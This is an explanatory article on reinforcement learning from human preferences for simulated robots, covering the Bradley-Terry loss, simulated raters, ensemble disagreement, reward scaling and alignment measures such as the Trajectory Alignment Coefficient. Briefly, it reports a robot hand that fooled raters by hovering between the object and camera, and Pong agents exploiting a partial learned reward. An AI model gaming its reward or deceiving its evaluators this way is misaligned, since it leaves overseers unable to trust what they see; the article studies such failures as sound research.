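# Reducing disagreement between learned reward models and human raters during online reinforcement learning

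## The training loop, the tasks and the kinds of disagreement

Online reward learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, without a hand-written formula for scoring its behaviour. People watch and judge short clips of the agent's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learns from those judgements to predict a reward for each state and action, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. As the agent's behaviour changes, people judge new clips, and the reward model trains again on the old and new judgements together.

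The method belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known for its use in training chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to research on learning from preferences that began in 2011. Much of the work on simulated robots follows the design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

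Learning a reward from people is appealing because hand-written reward functions are hard to get right. A designer has to turn a loose aim such as "walk properly" into arithmetic on positions and speeds, and an agent that maximises the result may score well without doing what the designer wanted. Learning the reward removes the need to write this function, but the reward model can rank two pieces of behaviour in the opposite order from the human rater, and the agent then trains towards the wrong one.

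### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the simulator then computes the next state. For a walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles, heights and speeds, and the action is a set of joint torques. The policy is the rule that chooses actions. In practice it is a neural network that maps a state to a probability distribution over actions. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. A segment is a short continuous stretch of a trajectory.

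A reward function assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to each state $s$ and action $a$, and the return of a trajectory $\tau$ adds those numbers up. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, the paper behind a much-used algorithm of the same name, set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At that value a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. When researchers score a finished policy they normally drop the discount and report the plain sum of rewards over an episode, and "return" without further qualification means that plain sum.

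### Once round the loop

One example task is to teach a simulated walker, a torso on two legs, to walk to the right. The current policy controls the walker for some number of steps, which produces trajectories. The software cuts segments from these trajectories and pairs them. Each pair is a query, a request for one judgement.

A rater watches the two clips and says which is better. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. For the walker, the researchers gave raters written instructions to judge movement to the right first and use the height of the body's centre to break ties. A rater could also answer "tie", which the software recorded as an even split between the clips, or "can't tell", in which case it discarded the query.

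The reward model then trains on all the judgements so far. A formula turns the difference between two segments' total predicted rewards into a probability that a rater prefers one to the other, and training adjusts the model so that the segments raters preferred tend to have the higher totals. The policy then trains on the predicted rewards, which changes its behaviour, and raters see the new behaviour in the next round of queries.

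Methods differ in when they ask raters for judgements. In PEBBLE, training on the locomotion tasks stops for a feedback session every 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes. Lee and colleagues put 140 queries to the rater in each session on the simpler robots and 70 on a four-legged one when the label budget (the total number of judgements a method may ask for) was 1,400. Each segment was 50 steps long. Christiano and colleagues instead ran acting, judging and refitting at the same time. They gradually reduced the number of queries per unit of training, reaching half the initial rate after two million steps.

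In either arrangement, raters see very little of what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues put the share at less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the policy trains on rewards that the reward model extrapolates from the clips raters judged.

### Online and offline feedback

Raters give online feedback while the policy is training, by judging behaviour it has produced, and offline feedback before training begins, by judging a fixed set of behaviour.

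In practice, online and offline feedback differ in which states the labels cover. An untrained walker mostly falls over, so judgements of its early clips train the reward model to distinguish bad falls from less bad ones. A policy that has learned to take steps reaches states unlike anything in those clips, where the reward model's predictions are close to guesses. Online feedback lets a rater catch the error, because the next queries come from the new behaviour. But raters have to be available throughout the run, and the reward function keeps changing while the policy is being trained to maximise it. Offline feedback avoids both problems, and several research groups can work from the same fixed set of labels.

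Christiano and colleagues mixed the two on their robot tasks, collecting a quarter of their comparisons from a randomly initialised policy at the outset and the rest during training. In the kind of online system Kaufmann and colleagues survey, the agent keeps training while it waits for raters' answers, so nobody has to watch continuously.

### Soft actor-critic and the replay buffer

In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Many of the experiments on simulated robots use soft actor-critic (SAC), which was designed for continuous actions such as joint torques (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, *Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018). SAC trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy. The critic, or Q-function, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows its current policy.

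"Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. SAC maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's choice of action is, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that spread is worth against reward. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives and stops it from settling too early on one way of moving. At $\alpha=0$ the formula reduces to ordinary reward maximisation.

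SAC stores past transitions in a replay buffer. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. SAC draws a random batch of transitions and moves the critic's estimate for each state and action towards the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then moves the actor towards actions with high estimates. SAC is off-policy because the transitions may come from much older versions of the policy. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and the TRPO that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, learn only from fresh experience. They tend to be more stable but need many more simulator steps.

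In online reward learning, the reward model predicts the reward stored in each buffer entry. Whenever the model changes, the rewards already in the buffer no longer match its predictions.

### The test tasks

The experiments mostly use three families of simulated robot tasks, which come with reward functions that their designers wrote by hand. The agent has no access to this benchmark reward during reward learning but is scored with it afterwards.

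The oldest family of tasks runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, through a library called Gym, now maintained as Gymnasium. Hopper is a one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that moves in a vertical plane. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, it earns 1 point for every step on which it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the figure drops too low or tips too far. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode would therefore score about 1,000 points, so a reported return near 1,000 may not mean that it learned to move forward.

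HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner with nine links and eight joints, according to Gym's *Half Cheetah* page. Its reward is forward speed minus a control cost. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah* page, which covers a version that reports the two terms separately, lists their weights as 1.0 and 0.1. Reacher is a two-jointed arm whose fingertip should reach a target. In Gymnasium, its reward becomes more negative as the fingertip gets further from the target, so good returns are near zero.

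Researchers sometimes alter these tasks. If an episode ends when Hopper falls, the agent can learn something about the goal even when the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from feedback.

The DeepMind Control Suite has its own bodies, also simulated in MuJoCo: a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a humanoid. Their tasks are to stand, walk or run, and the score is again return. The cheetah closely resembles Gym's, with MotrixLab's *Half-Cheetah Robot* page listing seven main body parts and six controlled joints. However, the two suites use different reward functions for it, so their returns are not directly comparable.

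Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated Sawyer robot arm, including pushing a drawer closed, sweeping a block into a hole and fitting a nut over a peg. The policy chooses small changes in the position of the hand, whose orientation stays fixed. Each task has a dense reward, which gives partial credit at every step. Because reward values do not directly show whether a policy completed the task, *Meta-World* (2019) defines a separate success test for each task and uses that for scoring, and *Meta-World+* (2025) reports the mean success rate over the evaluation tasks. Papers differ in how strictly they apply the test. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an episode as a success only if the success condition holds at the last step, so a robot that pushes a block into place and then knocks it out again fails.

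### Simulated raters

In most of these experiments no person judges anything. A script reads the benchmark reward, adds it up over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. Papers call such a simulated rater a scripted teacher or a synthetic oracle. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, write the error-free version as

$$y=\begin{cases}(1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s^0_t,a^0_t) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

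where $r$ is the benchmark reward, $H$ is now the length of the segment, and $y$ puts all its weight on whichever of the two segments the script prefers.

Researchers use scripts in place of human raters partly because scripts return answers immediately. Comparing a few algorithms on several tasks, with ten runs of each, takes hundreds of runs, and Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time for a single run.

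The other reason is that a simulated rater makes it possible to measure exactly how well the finished policy does what the rater wanted. Nobody can look up the reward function in a person's head, but a simulated rater's labels come from the benchmark reward, so the policy's return can be computed under that same reward. Lee and colleagues divide this return by that of an agent trained directly on the benchmark reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons did not lower the return. On Meta-World they use success rates instead, so the score there does not measure quite the same quantity that produced the labels. A script can also label any number of extra pairs without human effort, including pairs the reward model never trained on, which shows exactly where the model ranks behaviour wrongly.

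A perfect simulated rater is unrealistically good, and B-Pref also includes scripts that make mistakes on purpose. A deeper limitation is that even a flawless script represents a person only to the extent that the benchmark reward matches what the person would have wanted.

### Three things called disagreement

Suppose the walker has produced two clips. In clip A it moves quickly right by hopping on one leg and dragging the other. In clip B it walks more slowly on both legs. Papers use "disagreement" for three different things that can happen next.

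The reward model may predict a higher total reward for clip A while the rater picks clip B. This is model-rater disagreement. The model is wrong by the rater's judgement, and the policy will learn to hop as a result. The disagreement can be detected only after the rater has labelled the pair. Whether it exists also depends on the rater. If the benchmark reward depends mainly on speed, a simulated rater picks clip A, and the same reward model agrees with it.

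Even careful raters may disagree with each other. One may follow the instruction to prioritize movement to the right and pick clip A, while another thinks the hop looks wrong and picks clip B. If both labels enter the training set, a reward model can match at most one of them. Experiments that use a single error-free script for the labels leave this problem out, because the script always gives the same answer to the same pair.

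Disagreement can also arise inside the reward model. Researchers often train an ensemble of several reward models on the same labels. The models differ because they start from different random weights or train on different random samples of the data. Lee and colleagues used three in *PEBBLE*. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 that the rater prefers clip A. The spread of these numbers is the ensemble disagreement, and a wide spread signals that the labels so far don't establish which clip the rater prefers. Computing the disagreement needs no new labels, so Christiano and colleagues could use it to decide which pairs to send to a rater. In *PEBBLE*, "disagreement sampling" means choosing pairs this way.

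Ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty, which can be low when the ensemble's prediction is wrong and high when it is right. For example, if the rater picks clip B after all three models put the probability of the rater preferring clip A at 0.9, the models agree but are wrong. If they had put it at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, they would disagree, but their average of 0.4 would correctly favour clip B.

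## Fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons

A rater says which of two clips is better, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The standard method therefore fits the reward model by using it to predict the rater's answers. Christiano and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017, and most later work on simulated robots uses their formula.

### From rewards to a probability

The formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item in the Bradley-Terry model has a positive strength $w$, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. In reward learning the items are segments, and the strength of a segment is the exponential of its total predicted reward. If $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ is its total over segment $\sigma$, the probability that the rater prefers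 $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad\text{where } w_i=e^{\hat R(\sigma^i)}\text{ and }\Delta=\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $w_1$ gives the second, which depends only on $\Delta$, the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

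The formula assumes that raters give a good moment the same weight at the start of a clip as at the end, because the sum has no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues note that a discounted sum would also be reasonable. The exponential implies that raters often make mistakes when two clips are close in value, and almost never when they are far apart.

### The cross-entropy loss

Let $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ be the weights that a label puts on the two segments. If the rater picks the first clip, $\mu=(1,0)$. The loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs is

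$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D}\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1],$$

where the minus sign applies to both terms. When every label picks a winner, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the full set of answers, so minimising it finds the reward model under which those answers are most likely.

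Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. It then gives a probability of 0.731 that the rater prefers the first. If the rater picks the first clip, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.731=0.313$. If the rater picks the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.269=1.313$.

The gradient determines how strongly each answer changes the model. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals is $\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]-\mu(1)$. If the model gives its preferred segment a probability of 0.731, the derivative's size is 0.269 when the rater agrees and 0.731 when the rater disagrees, almost three times as large. The gradient isn't zero even when the model has the order right, so training keeps widening the gap between the totals, though more and more slowly.

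Every step's predicted reward has the same weight in the clip's total, so each receives the same gradient. One label therefore contains no information about which of the 50 steps made the clip better. The network can learn this only from many labelled clips that share some kinds of state and differ in others.

For a tie, $\mu=(0.5,0.5)$. In the example, a tie gives a loss of 0.813 and a gradient of size 0.231, which moves the two totals closer together. The loss is lowest, at $\ln 2=0.693$, when the totals are equal. A tie is evidence that the two clips are about equally good, but the software discards "can't tell" answers, so they have no effect on the model.

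### Allowing for random answers

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Under the plain formula such an answer is nearly impossible, and the loss on it can be very large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, with each clip equally likely:

$$\hat P'=0.9\,\hat P+0.05.$$

In the example, the probability drops from 0.731 to 0.708. The change matters much more when the rater contradicts a confident prediction, as the table below shows. The first column gives the predicted total of the clip the rater chose minus that of the other clip.

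| Difference | Plain loss | Plain gradient size | Loss with 10% random answers | Gradient size with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.345 | 0.250 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 1.231 | 0.606 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 2.882 | 0.107 |

In the last row, the allowance for random answers reduces the contradicting label's influence by about nine-tenths. This protects the model from rater mistakes, but it also weakens the correction when the rater is right and the model is badly wrong, because the formula treats both cases the same way.

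### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues built a system with three separate processes. In the first, the agent acted and produced trajectories. In the second, raters compared one- to two-second clips from those trajectories. The third refitted the reward model to the comparisons and sent the model's new parameters back to the first.

The rewards can therefore change at any moment while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms because these had worked under changing rewards in earlier research. They used standard settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which they adjusted because TRPO can explore too little when the reward keeps changing.

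For the robot tasks, the reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network learned from its own bootstrap sample of $N$ comparisons, drawn at random with replacement from a database of $N$ comparisons. Each sample repeated some comparisons and omitted others, so the networks learned from somewhat different data.

A network with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred labels without learning anything that applies to new clips. To guard against this, the researchers held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, as a validation set for each network. The loss on this set measures how well the network predicts raters' answers to pairs it has not trained on. The researchers also added an $\ell_2$ penalty, which raises the loss when the weights are large, and adjusted its strength during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and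 1.5 times the training loss.

### Results on the robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight MuJoCo tasks from Gym. They removed the penalty on large torques from the benchmark rewards because a rater cannot see torques in a video. On each task they compared ordinary reinforcement learning on the benchmark reward, one run that used 700 queries to human raters, and runs that used 350, 700 and 1,400 queries to a simulated rater. They reported learning curves of the benchmark reward but no table of final returns.

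With 700 labels, the system's average performance nearly matched that of training on the benchmark reward on all the tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400 simulated labels, the system did slightly better than training on the benchmark reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, because it gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the policy gets useful signals earlier.

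Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated labels, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human feedback did significantly better. Raters were told to prioritize standing upright, which was more useful guidance than the benchmark reward's small bonus for staying upright. The raters were therefore working towards a somewhat different goal from the benchmark reward, and as a result the policy scored higher on that reward.

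The comparison between human and simulated raters is fairly weak evidence. Each human curve comes from a single run, while each of the other curves averages five. One of the researchers gave the feedback for Reacher and HalfCheetah, and progress on Hopper was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

Other researchers have also had trouble repeating the experiments exactly. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rebuilt the set-up with SAC and reports that the original omitted the code, the frame rates needed to work out clip lengths, and the size of the penalties that replaced ending episodes early. It was also unclear whether the reward model's input included the robot's position. If it did, the task was much easier, because the reward for running is proportional to the change in position.

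### Atari games and new behaviours

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human queries per game, but the system had more difficulty matching ordinary reinforcement learning here. With 3,300 simulated labels, it matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. The 5,500 human labels often did only about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers list rater mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible reasons for this gap. On Enduro, a driving game, human feedback did better than reinforcement learning from the game score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

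The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function. The researchers trained Hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 queries and HalfCheetah to run on one leg with 800, each using less than an hour of a person's time. The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

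The post also describes a failure that better agreement between the reward model and raters would not have fixed. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera. Raters approved because the hand appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

### Which parts of the system mattered

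Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time to find out what each contributed. On the robot tasks, they ran each variant five times with 700 labels from a simulated rater.

Collecting every label at the start of training worked particularly badly. The reward model captured only part of the benchmark reward, and a policy that maximises a partial reward can behave strangely. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

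This experiment is the paper's main evidence for online feedback. The system's early clips come from an untrained policy, so the experiment shows that labels on poor behaviour are not enough. It doesn't test whether a fixed set of clips that already included skilled behaviour would be enough.

The full system sent raters the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most. Replacing this rule with random choice had mixed effects, and on some tasks random choice did better. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation because it picks pairs the model is uncertain about, regardless of whether a rater's answer would improve the policy.

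Clip length made a large difference. With single-step clips, the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from raters with several different objectives, tested lengths of 50, 35 and 1 step with 300 queries per rater. Changing the length had a much larger effect than switching from random queries to ones chosen by uncertainty.

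In another variant, the simulated rater gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict that number by minimising squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains far more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of rewards varies widely on these tasks, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

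The researchers also tried a single network in place of the ensemble, and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) in place of the $\ell_2$ penalty, but they drew no separate conclusion about either in their discussion. They didn't test the 10% allowance for random answers on its own, and a simulated rater that never errs would have been a poor test of it.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

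Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose someone adds a constant $c$ to the predicted reward at every step. For two clips of $k$ steps each,

$$(\hat R(\sigma^1)+kc)-(\hat R(\sigma^2)+kc)=\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2),$$

so every probability stays the same and the loss does too. Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore give no information about this offset. It makes no difference to which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, though it can when episodes end early.

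The missing offset reflects a limit on what raters can express. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a rater who sees two poor clips can call them equal but cannot report that both are bad. They also note that each two-way choice conveys only one bit of information, and propose rating clips individually instead.

The loss does depend on the scale of the predicted rewards. Doubling every reward in the example raises the difference from 1 to 2 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.881. Whether the labels can determine the right scale depends on how consistent the rater is. If a rater who saw the same pair many times chose the first clip 73% of the time, the difference calculated from the formula would be close to 1. If the rater chose it every time, the labels would show only that the difference is positive.

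Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. They work out which changes to the reward function would leave all the answers the same, given unlimited comparisons. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no answers if raters never make mistakes. If raters make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the scale can be recovered from the error rates, so noisy answers carry more information than perfect ones. Noisy comparisons between segments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, including the offset. This requires comparing segments of different lengths, which the usual experiments don't do.

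Skalse and colleagues conclude that noise-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of trajectories, may not be enough to find the best policy when the environment is random. For example, if a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the order alone doesn't settle whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that noisy comparisons do determine the best policy, provided raters can observe everything relevant.

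The noisy result also depends on knowing how noisy the rater is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* writes the preference probability with an extra parameter $\beta$, which multiplies the difference between returns and measures the rater's consistency. Doubling $\beta$ while halving all the rewards gives the same probabilities. Christiano and colleagues' formula in effect fixes $\beta$ at 1, so the size of the learned rewards depends partly on how consistent the rater was. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this link between reward size and consistency to simulate noisy raters. It rescales each benchmark reward until the average preference probability is 0.9, which makes the noise comparable across tasks with very different returns.

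Labels from an error-free script, which most experiments on simulated robots use, give no information about scale. Once the model orders every pair correctly, scaling up its rewards always lowers the loss. In the example, doubling the rewards cuts the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, and no finite scale minimizes the loss. The final scale depends on incidental choices such as the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty and the number of updates.

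### Why the rewards need normalising

An arbitrary reward scale is a problem for the algorithm that trains the policy. SAC, for instance, adds an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ to the reward. If the predicted rewards grow tenfold and $\alpha$ stays the same, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, and the policy explores less. The suitable learning rate also depends on the size of the rewards.

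Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The Atari value let them keep the training settings that others had tuned for the real game scores.

For one reward model, this normalisation cannot change how the model orders two clips of equal length, so it does not affect agreement with the rater. In an ensemble, it can change which clip the averaged prediction favours. Suppose three networks predict that clip A's total reward exceeds clip B's by 0.2, 0.3 and −2, and the third network's rewards are ten times as large as the others'. The plain average is −0.5, which favours clip B. Dividing the third network's prediction by ten first gives an average of 0.1, which favours clip A. Christiano and colleagues normalised each network separately before averaging,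 so that no network had more influence on the average just because its rewards were larger.

Later papers handle scale differently. On MuJoCo tasks, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) normalised rewards by a running mean and standard deviation before averaging them across three networks. On Atari, it passed rewards through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* left out the constant terms in the network's layers, because comparisons cannot determine an offset, and normalised the output before training policies on it.

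Another option is to end the network with a tanh function, which keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1. This bounds the scale of the rewards but doesn't determine it. Over 50 steps, the totals of two clips can still differ by up to 100, and a difference of 5 already gives a probability above 0.99.

### What is still standard

The formula and the loss have barely changed since 2017. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2017 formulation as standard and says that most methods follow it closely, adding only ways to reduce the number of labels needed or to train the policy better. *PrefMoE* (2026) redesigns the reward network but keeps the summed rewards, the cross-entropy loss and the label of 0.5 for ties.

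The ensemble of three also remains common. *LEMUR* uses three networks with the Bradley-Terry loss as its example of ordinary practice. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains three networks, using 50-step segments of the DeepMind walker labelled by an error-free script. Its networks are larger than the originals, with three layers of 256 units and a tanh output.

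Later work has changed other parts of the 2017 system. SAC has replaced TRPO in many of these experiments, and training often alternates between the reward model and the policy, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model provides the labels and the policy controls a simulated robot arm. The formulas in *PrefMoE* and in the paper by Muslimani and colleagues omit the 10% allowance for random answers. Some work still penalizes large weights, but *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* fixes the penalty's strength in advance rather than adjusting it against held-out labels.

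In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) call the Bradley-Terry model widely used but caution that it may not match how people choose. Among the alternatives they describe, the Preference Transformer gives some steps in a clip more weight than others, and regret-based models replace the sum of rewards with a measure of how far each action fell short of the best one. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings of more than two clips. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best clip from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

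## Measuring how far a reward model departs from its raters

One way to check a reward model is to count how many of a rater's comparisons it reproduces, which requires only labels. The other is to compare it directly with the reward function it was meant to recover, which is possible only when someone has written that function down.

### Pairwise accuracy and held-out loss

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the rater did. To compute it, researchers add up the predicted rewards over each segment and check whether the segment the rater chose has the higher total. Random guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy can't cover pairs that the rater called equal, because neither order is right.

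Held-out loss is the average cross-entropy loss on labelled pairs that the model did not train on. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how large the predicted differences are. Suppose a reward model orders nine of ten held-out pairs correctly, and its total predicted rewards for the two options differ by 1 in every pair. The average loss is 0.413. Multiplying every predicted reward by ten does not change how the model orders the pairs, but it raises the average loss to 1.0, almost all of it from the one wrong pair. That is higher than the loss of 0.693 for a model that guesses, giving every pair a probability of 0.5.

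Labels from an error-free script increase the scale of the rewards during training, so held-out loss can rise while the model's ordering of behaviour stays the same or improves. The loss is still useful for spotting overconfident predictions, but accuracy measures disagreement between the model and its raters more directly.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is a rank correlation between a rater's ordering of trajectories and the ordering that a reward function gives them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it as a way to grade reward functions without knowing the true one. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 that makes allowance for ties:

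$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the rater and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the rater ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

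For example, suppose a rater strictly orders ten pairs. The reward model orders seven the same way, two the opposite way, and gives equal totals to the last. Then $P=7$, $Q=2$, $X_0=1$ and $Y_0=0$, so

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}}=\frac{7-2}{\sqrt{10\times 9}}=\frac{5}{9.49}=0.53.$$

If the model had ordered the tied pair correctly, the score would have been 0.6, and if it had reversed it, 0.4.

Without ties, TAC contains the same information as pairwise accuracy. The formula reduces to $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, and accuracy is $a=P/(P+Q)$, so

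$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}}=a-(1-a)=2a-1.$$

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a TAC of 0.6, and an accuracy of 50% to a TAC of 0, so the same result can seem quite different depending on which measure a paper reports.

Pairs that both the rater and the reward function tie drop out of the TAC formula, so a reward function gets no credit for matching a rater's "equal". A reward function that ties every pair has no score, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Raters sometimes call clips equal, but neural networks almost never predict exactly equal totals. If a rater ties two of ten pairs and the network orders the other eight as the rater did, its TAC is only $8/\sqrt{8\times 10}=0.89$. Researchers could count small predicted differences as ties, but the score would then depend on the cut-off they chose.

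Raters can also judge gambles between trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving task with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, higher than the 0 for staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The person's ranking of the four options still matches the ranking by return on five of the six pairs, so TAC is $(5-1)/6=0.67$. Comparing only the three certain outcomes would have given a perfect score, even though the penalty for crashing is too small.

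### Which changes to a reward leave TAC the same

Some changes to a reward function don't affect which policy is best, so they shouldn't affect a good measure either. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change TAC in tasks that never end.

Potential-based shaping is a common way of giving an agent hints. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. If two trajectories start in the same state, their returns shift by the same amount and their order is unchanged. This condition is also necessary, because if the distributions of starting states differ, some choice of $\Phi$ reverses the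 order.

The short segments used in online reward learning usually don't meet this condition. They start in different states and stop partway, so the potential of the final state remains in the sum. Suppose segment A has a total reward of 5 and segment B has a total of 4, and both start at potential 0. Segment A ends at potential 0 and segment B at potential 3. Ignoring the discount, shaping changes the totals to 5 and 7, which reverses the order. Both reward functions have the same best policy but get different scores on this pair. A low score on segments can therefore overstate how much harm a reward model would do in training.

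### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose a reward function. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated 4×4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a simulated rater's ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers generated from the task's own score but presented as a domain expert's.

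In each round, participants chose between two reward functions, and the right choice was the one that trained better agents. Each participant did some rounds with only the reward functions, some with each function's TAC as well, and some with TAC and a plot comparing the rankings. They chose correctly 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with it and 95% with TAC and the plot. Average workload on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.19 without TAC, 1.96 with it and 1.83 with TAC and the plot. Participants also finished faster on average with TAC, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the times exclude the work of ranking the trajectories.

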